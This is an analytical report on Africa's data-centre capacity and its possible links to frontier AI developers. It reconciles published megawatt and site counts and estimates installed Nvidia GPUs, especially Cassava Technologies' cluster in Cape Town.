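# Africa's data centres and their traceable links to frontier AI

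## What would connect an African data centre to frontier AI

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store information and do work for people elsewhere. Africa has few data centres, with under one percent of the world's capacity according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training and running them. The two are linked because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services from South Africa and also supply computing to the leading AI developers. This link does not show whether any computer in an African data centre helps to make a frontier model, runs one for users, or earns money for the companies behind it. African minerals and data-labelling work also tie the continent to AI, but not through data centres.

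### Inside a data centre

The computers, or servers, stand in metal cabinets called racks, about two metres tall. Storage, networking equipment, cooling, batteries and backup generators support them. Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage uses about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% at an efficient site run by a big cloud company to over 30% at a less efficient one that a single firm runs for itself.

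In a colocation site, the owner rents out space and power, and the tenants bring their own computers. A hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, rents out the computers too. It offers them in cloud regions, which are named locations with one or more data centres each. Amazon has a region in Cape Town and Google has one in Johannesburg. *Beyond Energy* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of running language models, lists both but cautions that the buildings may not be in the listed city. A hyperscaler can also rent space in another company's building, so a cloud region and a colocation site may be at the same address.

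An AI cluster is a set of AI chips wired together to work on the same job. AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a common rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so these racks need liquid cooling. A colocation site with plenty of spare power may still be unable to house one if it lacks liquid cooling.

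### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. Developers split it over thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange results before continuing. A slow connection anywhere delays the rest, so the chips are placed close together. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million.

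A developer could in principle spread a training run over several sites to use spare power in different places. But each extra connection adds a possible point of failure, and Epoch AI's best guess was that developers would mostly keep to single sites through late 2027. A modest African site is therefore unlikely to host part of a large training run. It could more plausibly host experiments, some of which need far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats an estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

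Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it is much easier to spread across separate sites. One user's request does not depend on another's, so a company can answer them with many separate groups of chips. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page on inference performance, reports that a single server with eight B300 GPUs ran DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, at 70,326 tokens (word fragments) per second. A system of 288 GB300 GPUs reached 2,494,310. The small system therefore processed about as many tokens per second per chip as the large one, roughly 8,800 against 8,700. The best closed models may well need more than eight chips, but probably far fewer than a training cluster uses.

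Inference can run in Africa, but being closer to users is not much of a reason to put it there. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, while a frontier model takes something like 10 seconds to write a thousand words, according to Epoch AI's figures. A user in Nairobi would hardly notice whether the chips were in Kenya or Texas. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games might be exceptions, and some customers might have legal reasons to keep their data in the country.

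In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of the hyperscalers' cloud regions and sorted the world's countries into a "Compute North" whose AI chips are relevant for training, a "Compute South" whose chips are more relevant for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI chips. The classification is based on what the hardware suits and does not establish that anyone trained or ran a frontier model on it.

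### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Operators describe their sites in megawatts (MW), and several figures can be correct for one site. The IT load is the electrical power available to the computers. Total facility power also covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power.

A site with an IT load of 10 MW and a PUE of 1.4 has a total facility power of 14 MW (10 × 1.4). Anyone who reads an advertised 14 MW as IT load overstates the power available for computing by 40%.

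PUE is the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, averaged over time. The ratio at peak matters more for sizing a site, and it is slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025. The world average is 1.41, according to an IEA figure cited in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. The AI data centres in Epoch AI's database typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity.

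A site's power capacity can give a rough ceiling on the number of AI chips it holds. A current chip draws around 1,000 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment. At about 1,740 watts per chip, the 10 MW site could hold about 5,700 chips if it held nothing else, but a colocation site full of bank servers might hold none.

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be very useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 became the standard unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Analysts divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure (about 1.98 quadrillion), then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a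 thousand of them equal about 2,300 H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the H100-equivalent an "imperfect proxy", and memory is one reason. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 and 80 for the H100, with the H200's memory also faster. Both chips count as one H100-equivalent, though the H200 can hold a larger model and supply data to its processor more quickly.

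Chips can differ much more in inference capacity than in peak operations. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, Nvidia's newer GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, but a much smaller lead in peak 8-bit operations, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). However, in a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed.

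The H100-equivalent also leaves out networking. A thousand H100s in one hall count the same as a thousand spread across fifty universities, but only the ones in the hall are of much use for a large training run.

### Who owns the building, who owns the chips, and who uses them

The developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 their computing power ranged from the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at OpenAI to about 600,000 at SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese laboratories also count as frontier developers, but Epoch AI does not yet estimate their computing power.

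OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies, but the parents need many of those chips for other things.

A data centre's building, its chips and the work run on them can belong to three different parties. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it. Microsoft rents some computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Outside investors may also own part of a site or hold it as security for a loan.

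A data centre's user can also change without any change to the building that a satellite photograph would reveal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for itself, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Ownership of an African data centre is therefore weak evidence of who uses it, and companies often keep the user's identity secret.

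### Four kinds of link

A training link exists where a frontier developer trains models on computers at the site. If an American developer rented a hall of linked chips in Morocco and ran experiments there for its next model, that would be a training link even if the final training run took place in Texas. A Moroccan university that trained its own small language model in the same hall would not create one.

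An inference link requires a frontier model to run on computers at the site. For example, a cloud company might install a few racks in Johannesburg so that requests from South African banks never leave the country. The developer need not be involved. Some developers publish their trained models for anyone to download, and a Kenyan start-up could create a link by running one of these on its own server, provided the model is capable enough to count as frontier.

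With an access link, the site or its owner sells access to a frontier model that runs somewhere else. For example, a Nigerian telephone company could sell chatbot subscriptions from its data centre in Lagos and forward every question to servers in Ireland. When it is unclear where the model runs, forwarding is probably a safer assumption than an inference link, even if the customer buys from and pays a local company. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes African businesses and researchers as historically dependent on cloud regions abroad, usually in Europe or the United States.

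An ownership or finance link means the site shares an owner, an investor or a chip supplier with frontier developers. For example, if a pension fund held shares in both a Ghanaian colocation company and an American AI developer, the Ghanaian site would have this link even if it contained no AI chips. Such financial ties can be very large. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to back as much as $105 billion of financing for OpenAI's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

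### Why a shared supplier shows so little

Nearly every AI site in the world shares a supplier with the frontier developers. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Finding Nvidia chips in a Kigali data centre would therefore not show a link to a frontier developer, because they would be expected there with or without one.

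AI chips are not usually used for frontier work, and neither is the computing of a shared cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that the five big developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models, image generation, biology and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. At Google, for example, about half of machine-learning computing goes to the cloud business, which serves all kinds of outside customers, and much of the remainder supports Google's own products.

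Anyone who buys an Nvidia chip gives money to Nvidia, which helps to finance OpenAI, but this applies as much to a hospital in Norway as to an African data centre. While chips are scarce, a chip that goes to an African university is also one that a frontier developer cannot buy.

### Grading the evidence

Since the parties say so little, each claimed link needs its own grade for how well the public record supports it. Links at the same site can differ, since one data centre could have a documented access link and a training link claimed only in a press release.

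| Grade | What the public record holds | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Someone in a position to know, such as the developer or the cloud company, states in a contract, filing or technical document that the link exists | The contract ends, the service closes, or a better source contradicts the statement |
| Inferred | Established facts make the link likely, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it | A direct statement raises it to documented; another good explanation of the same facts lowers it |
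| Announced only | A company or government has said that the link will exist | Proof of operation raises it; a cancellation removes it |
| No public evidence found | A search of the relevant sources turned up nothing | Any of the evidence above |

Announcements get a low grade as evidence because plans can change, even in rich countries with experienced builders. Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of a large site in Wisconsin. If an AI developer has promised to train models at a site, the training link stays "announced only" until there is evidence that the developer has moved in, even if the building is finished.

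An inference gets stronger as independent sources agree. Several reports that repeat the same press release count as one source. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of the Abilene site, including company statements and its own estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, close enough for Epoch AI to settle on 147 MW.

How strongly a failed search counts against a link depends on whether the link would have left a public record. Cloud companies publish lists of the models they offer in each region because customers need them, so a model's absence from the Cape Town list is decent evidence that Amazon does not sell it there. A private lease between a developer and a colocation company might not appear in any public document, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

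## Counting Africa's data-centre capacity

Most recent articles on African data centres take their figures from the Africa Data Centres Association (ADCA), the industry's trade body. Its 2026 economic report, produced with the firm Rising Advisory, put active capacity at 360 MW, with another 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. It put Africa's share of the world total at 0.6%, as Mzekandaba reported in *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (2026).

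The 0.6% is about right, but the 360 MW is probably too low for most purposes. Other counts suggest that Africa had roughly 560 MW of commercial data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which would still be less than 1% of the world's.

### What the 360 MW covers

Algerian Radio's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026) describes the 360 MW as active IT load. *The 0.6% Reality Check*, a commentary on the ADCA report by the Nigerian operator Rack Centre, cites the report's average PUE of 1.67 for the continent. At that ratio, 360 MW of IT load needs about 600 MW of facility power.

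Press accounts of the report do not make clear whether the association's 360 MW includes the data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built in South Africa.

Xalam Analytics' *The State of African Digital Infrastructure* (2025) has clearer definitions. It estimates that Africa had about 500 MW of live IT load in January 2025, in about 200 commercial sites, which lease space and power to outside customers. Xalam also includes hyperscalers' own buildings "where applicable", but leaves out private facilities such as a bank's own data centre. Capacity counts as live if it is active, under lease or ready to lease.

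The association's 2026 figure is 140 MW below Xalam's estimate from a year earlier, even though the industry grew in between. The association must have left out something that Xalam includes, most likely hyperscalers' own buildings. It may also have counted only capacity that is fitted out or in use.

A third figure comes from Arizton's *Africa Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio*, a commercial database of 142 operating sites in 14 countries. Arizton doesn't state the current total, but it puts upcoming capacity at 2.46 GW, more than 4.4 times what now operates, which implies a current base of about 560 MW. It counts only the finished buildings on a campus, and it counts capacity once when one provider rents space inside another's site, such as a cloud region in a colocation building.

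Arizton's figure fits well with Xalam's. Teraco, South Africa's largest operator, completed 30 MW near Johannesburg in August 2025 and 32 MW in Cape Town in November. Adding these to Xalam's 500 MW gives 562 MW, though the close match is partly coincidental, since Xalam rounds its numbers and other operators expanded too. McKinsey's *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics* (Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined installed capacity of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco at under 500 MW. This is also compatible with Xalam's shares, which give those five countries about 425 MW in January 2025, or 487 MW with Teraco's additions.

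These estimates are not fully independent, because analysts all rely heavily on operators' announcements. Still, the estimate of roughly 560 MW of commercial IT load at the end of 2025 is easier to defend than 360 MW, and it has a known definition.

### Testing the total against Teraco

Large operators publish their own capacity, which can be used to check the totals. Teraco (2025) gives 189 MW of critical IT load: 70 MW at its Isando campus and 64 MW at Bredell (both near Johannesburg), 53 MW in Cape Town, and 2 MW in Durban. That is over half of the ADCA total and about a third of the 560 MW figure.

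South Africa has between 64% (Arizton) and 70% (Xalam) of Africa's capacity. If those shares hold for the ADCA total, the country has about 230–250 MW, leaving 40–60 MW for everyone except Teraco. The operator Africa Data Centres has 11.5 MW at one Cape Town site, and Equinix is expanding its Johannesburg site to 24 MW (Whitehead, 2026, *Equinix Scales Johannesburg Data Centre to 24MW*). Vantage, Open Access Data Centres and the three hyperscalers also operate in the country. It is hard to see how all of this fits into 40–60 MW unless the association left out the hyperscalers' own buildings. A continental total of 560 MW would leave about 170 MW for operators other than Teraco, which is much more plausible.

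Operators' totals can also include capacity they have not yet reported complete. TechCentral's *Teraco says it's completed JB4, a 50MW data centre* (2025) dates the completion of the Johannesburg expansion to August. When Teraco announced that expansion, it gave its total as 189 MW, including all 53 MW in Cape Town, but it did not announce that 32 MW of the Cape Town capacity was complete until November. MSP Channel's *Teraco announces JB7, a 40MW data centre expansion to its Isando Campus* gives a higher total of 228 MW because it includes the 40 MW building that Teraco was announcing. A count based on press releases should break each total down by building and include a building only once the operator has reported it complete.

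Even a careful total is likely to leave out hyperscalers' own data centres. The directory page *Cape Town data centre market* gives 64.5 MW for the city, the sum of two Teraco sites (3 MW and 50 MW) and the Africa Data Centres site. It presents this as a minimum because it has no figure for these, and Amazon's African cloud region is in Cape Town.

Paid databases may help with the count. *Data centre database* (Langham and Sherrington, 2026), produced for the research firm Analysys Mason, lists sites across the Middle East and Africa and records whether the owner is a hyperscaler. But it relies on public sources, so it may still lack a power figure for a building whose owner has never disclosed one.

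### Africa's share of the world total

If 360 MW is 0.6% of the world's capacity, the world has about 60 GW (360 MW ÷ 0.006). But Mzekandaba's article on the ADCA report puts global active capacity at 5.5 GW, with 1.5 GW under construction and 13.5 GW in the pipeline. Africa's 360 MW would be 6.5% of 5.5 GW, over ten times the 0.6% given in the same article.

The 5.5 GW cannot be a world total. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) expects 3.5 GW to open in 2026 and 2027 in Ashburn, Virginia, alone, more than twice what is supposedly under construction in the whole world. The same forecast also allows a rough calculation of the real total. Knight Frank, a property consultancy, expects 33 GW of new capacity worldwide over two years, at a growth rate of 24.6% a year. If the starting capacity is B, then:

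B × (1.246² − 1) = 33 GW, so B ≈ 60 GW

The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, either in the report or in the press coverage. Multiplying all three figures by ten gives global capacity of 55 GW active, 15 GW under construction and 135 GW in the pipeline. Africa's share of active capacity is then 0.65%. Its share of all three stages together is 0.61% (1,254 MW of 205 GW), which fits the association's statement that Africa's share will hold steady if every project goes ahead. The 5.5 GW figure may instead cover only some markets. In either case, it is the wrong denominator for Africa's share of global capacity.

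Africa's share of 60 GW is 0.6% using the association's narrower count of 360 MW and 0.9% using 560 MW, so it is less than 1% on either count.

Figures from the African Energy Chamber, an industry lobby group, give Africa a similar share, although the capacities are very different. *Data Centers Could Be the Spark Africa's Power Sector Needs* (2025), by the chamber's chairman, Ayuk, forecasts 2 GW for Africa in 2030 out of 249 GW worldwide, or 0.8%. It forecasts annual growth from 2024 of 9% for Africa and 11% for the world. These rates imply that Africa had about 1.2 GW in 2024 and the world about 133 GW, a share of 0.9%.

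Both totals are about double the other estimates or more. One reason may be that the chamber measures something else. Aris (2026), in *Africa’s data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities*, describes the 249 GW as demand for uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running when the mains fails. The chamber's share is still comparable with the ADCA's because the chamber uses the same measure for Africa and the world. Dividing one group's African figure by the other's world figure would not give a meaningful share.

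### Why counts of buildings say little about megawatts

Ayuk also counts 223 African data centres out of more than 11,800 worldwide and calls this "less than 0.02%", but the correct share is 1.9%. He probably put a percent sign after the fraction 0.019. Africa's share of data centres is about three times its share of megawatts by the ADCA count, because African sites tend to be small.

Published counts of African sites vary by a factor of more than three:

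| Sites | What the count covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Carrier-neutral sites (open to any telecom company) in sub-Saharan Africa | Teraco's *Africa’s data centres and cloud infrastructure*, summarising a report by the research firm Balancing Act |
| 126 | Existing sites in 14 countries, April 2026 | *Africa Colocation Data Center Portfolio Analysis Report 2026* |
| 142 | Existing sites in the same 14 countries | Arizton |
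| About 200 | Commercial sites at or above Tier III, a reliability standard | Xalam Analytics |
| 223 | Data centres in 38 countries, mid-2025 | Ayuk |
| 249 | Entries in the Data Centre Map directory, February 2026 | Intelpoint's *South Africa accounts for 25% of Africa’s 249 data centres* |
| 256 | Entries in an industry directory | *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* |

The counts vary mostly because compilers decided to include different facilities. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* gives both 256 and "over 140" data centres, and the smaller number covers only colocation and hyperscale sites.

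The number of buildings can also fall while capacity rises. Balancing Act's count of carrier-neutral sites fell from 75 to 72 as some smaller operators merged or left the market, even though total capacity grew. Teraco's two largest buildings each have 50 MW, 25 times as much as its Durban site. A conventional data centre draws 10–25 MW and a new AI-focused one 100 MW or more, according to Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026). One 100 MW site would add less than half a percent to a count of 249 buildings but about 18% to a total of 560 MW.

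### Where the megawatts are

Multiplying Xalam's 500 MW total by each country's share of IT load gives a rough figure for each country. The table lists these figures beside the directory counts from *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*. The averages are approximate because the directory and Xalam do not cover exactly the same sites.

| Countries | Listed sites | IT load, January 2025 | Average per site |
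|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 64 | About 350 MW | 5.5 MW |
| Nigeria (28 sites), Kenya (19), Morocco (14) and Egypt (13) | 74 | About 75 MW | 1 MW |
| Rest of Africa | 118 | About 75 MW | 0.6 MW |

South Africa has a quarter of Africa's data-centre buildings and around two thirds of the capacity. Its lead probably comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. According to Teraco, they account for up to 60% of the country's data-centre capacity, counting both what they own and what they rent.

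The figures for individual countries outside South Africa are much less reliable. Egypt often appears among the continent's four main hubs, but Arizton's figures put its upcoming capacity at 476 MW, nearly 28 times what exists. This implies that Egypt has only about 17 MW now, a third of the capacity of one large Teraco building.

For Nigeria, Ayuk gives 137 MW across 17 data centres, almost twice what Xalam allows for Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco and Egypt together. The market databases imply a much smaller figure. The *Africa Colocation Data Center Portfolio Analysis Report 2026*, which appears to describe an earlier edition of Arizton's database, shows South Africa and Nigeria together with over 70% of operating capacity. If South Africa's share is 64%, Nigeria's is at least about 6%, or roughly 35 MW. Ayuk describes his figure as the power capacity the sites require, so it may include cooling,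 or space that operators have planned but not yet equipped, though cooling alone could not explain a gap this large.

Capacity in Kenya and Morocco is even harder to determine, because the public estimates include them only as part of a group. Kenya has more sites than Egypt, 19 to 13, but there is too little evidence on megawatts to confirm that it also has more capacity.

### Growth to 2030

All the main forecasts show Africa's data-centre capacity growing quickly. Those that include a global comparison show world capacity growing about as fast or faster.

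| Forecast | Starting point | 2030 | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADCA | 360 MW | About 1.2 GW | Africa triples, the world quadruples |
| Xalam Analytics | About 500 MW | About 1 GW | No comparison |
| Jayaram and colleagues (demand in five countries) | About 0.4 GW | 1.5–2.2 GW | About 22% a year, against 18–27% |
| African Energy Chamber | About 1.2 GW in 2024 (implied) | 2 GW | 9% a year, against 11% |

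The ADCA comparison comes from Wolfenden (2026), in *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment*. The underlying figures give growth of 3.5 times for Africa and 3.7 times for the world, so Africa's share barely changes. In the comparison, these multiples are rounded to a tripling and a quadrupling, which taken literally would cut Africa's share from 0.6% to 0.45%.

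If world capacity quadrupled, Africa would need eight times its present capacity, or about 2.9 GW on the ADCA count, to double its share to 1.2%. Arizton's figures for existing and pipeline capacity total about 3 GW, but Africa would reach that only if every project opens.

The association's 1.2 GW has the same weakness. It is the sum of active, under-construction and planned capacity (360 + 238 + 656 = 1,254 MW), so it includes planned projects that may not go ahead. It also leaves out projects that companies have yet to announce. Pipeline totals depend heavily on which announcements the compiler believes. Baker McKenzie reports that recent plans could take South Africa alone past 1,200 MW, roughly the association's total for the whole continent. The April 2026 edition of the colocation database gave Morocco more than 60% of Africa's planned capacity, even though Morocco has few data centres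 today.

### Installed, sold and used capacity

A site's capacity can mean at least four things. Full-build capacity is what the site will have once the operator completes every phase. Installed capacity is what the working power and cooling equipment can support now. Sold capacity is the part that customers have leased, and used capacity is the power their computers draw.

A data centre's planned capacity can be much larger than its current operating load. Rack Centre gives 12 MW as the long-term capacity of its LGS2 site in Lagos. It designed the site's solar panels to cover 5.5% of that, or 0.66 MW, and reports that they now offset 43% of the first phase's operating load. If both percentages refer to the same solar output, the site is running at about 1.5 MW, an eighth of its long-term capacity.

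Wolfenden, citing the ADCA study, reports that only about a third of Africa's built capacity outside South Africa is live or fully fitted out. Kapitalis' *La part mondiale de l’Afrique bloquée à 0,6%* (2026), a Tunisian article on the same study, gives the one-third figure as average occupancy. On Wolfenden's version, much of the remaining space may need more equipment before anyone could use it, while on Kapitalis' version it could be ready for customers. The difference affects how soon an AI company could move in.

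South Africa's data-centre utilisation is about 74%, according to Wolfenden. This is within the 70–80% range that Jayaram and colleagues give as normal outside Africa. In Africa, they found rates as low as 40%. Operators have built ahead of demand, partly in the hope that hyperscalers and AI companies will come.

None of the four measures shows how much of the capacity is for AI. Power per rack is a better clue, since racks of AI chips draw much more than ordinary ones. But operators seldom publish what each rack draws, and they tend to advertise what a building could support, so a building described as AI-ready may contain no AI chips. Teraco calls its 50 MW building near Johannesburg "AI-ready", and its Cape Town site can take liquid cooling. According to Rack Centre's account of the ADCA report, most African operators are following a "ready-when-needed" approach, designing buildings so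 that customers can add AI chips later.

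## Finding the AI chips already installed

A data centre's power capacity sets only an upper limit on the number of AI chips it can run, so counting Africa's chips requires separate evidence. The largest well-documented cluster in Africa is in Cape Town, where Cassava Technologies, a UK-headquartered telecoms group that owns the operator Africa Data Centres, runs about 2,000 Nvidia H200s. The cluster has about 0.01% of the world's AI computing power. Cassava also plans to have 12,000 chips in five countries and hopes for 40,000 by 2030, and press reports sometimes confuse these figures with the number already installed.

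### Running, ordered and hoped for

An inventory should list each cluster's chip model, number of chips, date, source and status, which can be running, ordered or hoped for. Chips count as running if they have done work that left a record, such as a benchmark result. They count as ordered if a buyer has paid for them or contracted to buy them, even if they have arrived but nobody has switched them on. All other chips count as hoped for, even if the number given is precise.

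One way to find installed chips is the method Epoch AI used to build its database of over 500 GPU clusters, which it no longer maintains. Its researchers searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" and used a language model to pick out the names in the resulting articles. They added machines from public rankings and GPU rental sites, then looked up each one by hand. Each entry records whether the cluster is operating and how likely it is to exist as described. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025, so a cluster's absence from it is weak evidence that the cluster does not exist.

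The term "AI factory", which Nvidia uses for a computing system built for AI, is not much help in finding installed chips. Cassava's AI factory is a real cluster, but the "AI factory" that Dell launched in South Africa in 2024 appears from the public record to be a range of products and services for sale, and the launch does not identify a site where chips are installed.

### How many GPUs Cassava has in Cape Town

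Africa Data Centres' chief executive, Boyd Chislett, said in November 2026 that the Cape Town site had more than 2,000 GPUs, as Bannier reported in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a better source for what is running, because a machine has to complete a long calculation to get on the list. The Cape Town cluster ranked 36th in June 2026.

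The entry names the chip, the H200, but does not give the number of GPUs. It gives 285,696 "cores". According to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, this figure adds the cores of the ordinary processors to the streaming multiprocessors, the larger working units inside a GPU. Each server in the cluster has two 48-core processors and eight H200s, and an H200 has 132 multiprocessors. The number of GPUs follows:

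- Cores per server: (2 × 48) + (8 × 132) = 1,152
- Servers: 285,696 ÷ 1,152 = 248
- GPUs: 248 × 8 = 1,984

The division gives a whole number of servers, which is a good sign. Two other figures in the entry allow a rough check. The benchmark solved a system of about 5.6 million equations, and storing the coefficients takes about 252 terabytes. At 141 gigabytes per H200, that would fill the memory of about 1,790 GPUs, and benchmark runs usually leave some memory free. The cluster's speed also suggests about 1,800 GPUs, if each ran as fast as those in a Singapore H200 cluster on the TOP500 list. So 1,984 is probably right for the benchmark run, and Chislett's "more than 2,000" would fit if a few servers were not used in the run or arrived later.

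The entry also shows that the GPUs worked together on one calculation over InfiniBand, a fast network. The cluster could therefore train models as well as run them, though it has only about 2% of the computing power that xAI used to train Grok 4.

The ranking is voluntary, and many large machines never appear in it. The Cape Town cluster is the only one of its size in Africa to have entered, but there may be others.

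### The 12,000 and the 40,000

Cassava first promised 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by June 2025, according to TechCentral. It had about two thirds of that number running a year later.

The reports on the larger order contradict each other. Mzekandaba (2025), covering a speech by Cassava's founder and chairman, Strive Masiyiwa, reported in *Cassava’s Cape-based AI factory makes headway* that the company had recently acquired 12,000 Nvidia GPUs. Brainstorm, a South African technology magazine, also reported that Masiyiwa said the company had bought them, with 3,000 apparently meant for Cape Town and the rest for Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. But in May 2026 Cassava's chief executive for South Africa and Botswana, Ziaad Suleman, told ITWeb that deploying 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs was an "aspiration", and that the rollout would depend on demand, investment and capacity.

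Describing chips that way would be odd if the company already owned them. Cassava put the cost of the programme at up to $720 million, or $60,000 per GPU with supporting infrastructure. The Herald Ghana described this in November 2026 as a projected funding requirement, not money already spent, which also suggests that Cassava did not yet own the chips. Masiyiwa may have meant that Cassava had secured the right to buy 12,000 chips, since he had signed an agreement with Nvidia. Unless Cassava publishes a purchase contract or delivery record, the safest entry is about 2,000 running and about 10,000 planned, with an unconfirmed claim that Cassava has bought them.

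Sources also disagree on the total. Intelligent Data Centres' *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700 million AI data centre rollout* reported that Nvidia had delivered 3,000 GPUs to South Africa and that "a further" 12,000 would go to the other four countries, for a total of 15,000. Most other accounts include South Africa's 3,000 in the 12,000, so the magazine probably counted them twice. Its report that the 3,000 had arrived also looks premature, because the cluster had little more than 2,000 as late as November 2026.

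The figure of 40,000 by 2030 belongs in the "hoped for" category. Suleman told Bannier that the company has "a strategy" and "an aspiration", and that the final number will depend on what customers need and how the technology changes.

Johannesburg has no chips to count yet. Cassava has space there for a 20 MW installation, and in May Suleman described a Johannesburg AI factory as "just around the corner". By November the project had no construction or opening date, and he hoped only to move it forward within 12 months.

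Egypt is harder to classify. iAfrica reported in September 2026 that Vodafone Egypt and Cassava had launched the country's first AI factory, which rents out Nvidia GPUs and keeps customers' data in Egypt. The report does not give the model or number of chips. Bannier describes the same deal as a partnership, and in November The Herald Ghana still listed Egypt among the markets waiting for the programme to expand beyond South Africa. The service may well be running on a small number of chips, but an inventory should leave the number blank rather than assign Egypt a share of the 12,000. Cassava is also involved in a separate Egyptian data-centre project with Vodafone and the engineering company Elsewedy Electric. The first phase of that project is a planned 20 MW building, and the plan gives no information about chips.

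### What customers use the chips for

Cassava Technologies rents out GPUs and sells access to AI models and tools. In a March 2026 press release, it named two intended users of its GPU cluster. One is the CSIR, South Africa's national research council, which wants to use the cluster to spread AI among the country's researchers. The other is Zindi, a network of African data scientists. Brainstorm reported that 95% of Zindi's members use either laptops without GPUs or Google's Colab service, so even a small share of the cluster could make a difference to them.

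In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava would give computing power to several charities the foundation funds, which work in eight African countries including Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda. Cassava also wants to support models in African languages, starting with Swahili and then Zulu and Afrikaans. It offers mobile operators AI software for managing their networks.

These are mostly statements about what partners intend to do, and Cassava has not published usage figures. Vinay Hiralall of Liquid C2, Cassava's cloud business, gave the best evidence of real demand when he told Bannier that the AI factories had filled up sooner than expected, but he did not name the customers. None of the customers Cassava has named is a frontier developer, so there is no public evidence of a training link. An unnamed developer could in principle be renting part of the cluster for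 experiments.

### Other clusters

Published chip counts are very rare outside Cassava. ITWeb reported that the South African technology group Altron opened an AI factory with Nvidia in October 2025, but did not give the number or model of the factory's GPUs.

Morocco has a research supercomputer named Toubkal at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Benguerir. TOP500's *Mohammed VI Polytechnic University* entry lists it as a 2020 machine with 71,232 cores, all in ordinary Intel processors. It fell from 98th place in November 2020 to 383rd in November 2025. The entry shows no AI chips, but the website OwnYourAI describes sections of the machine with Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs, which researchers used to develop models for Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. OwnYourAI's account is second-hand and does not give the number of chips. The Darija work would not count as a training link in any case.

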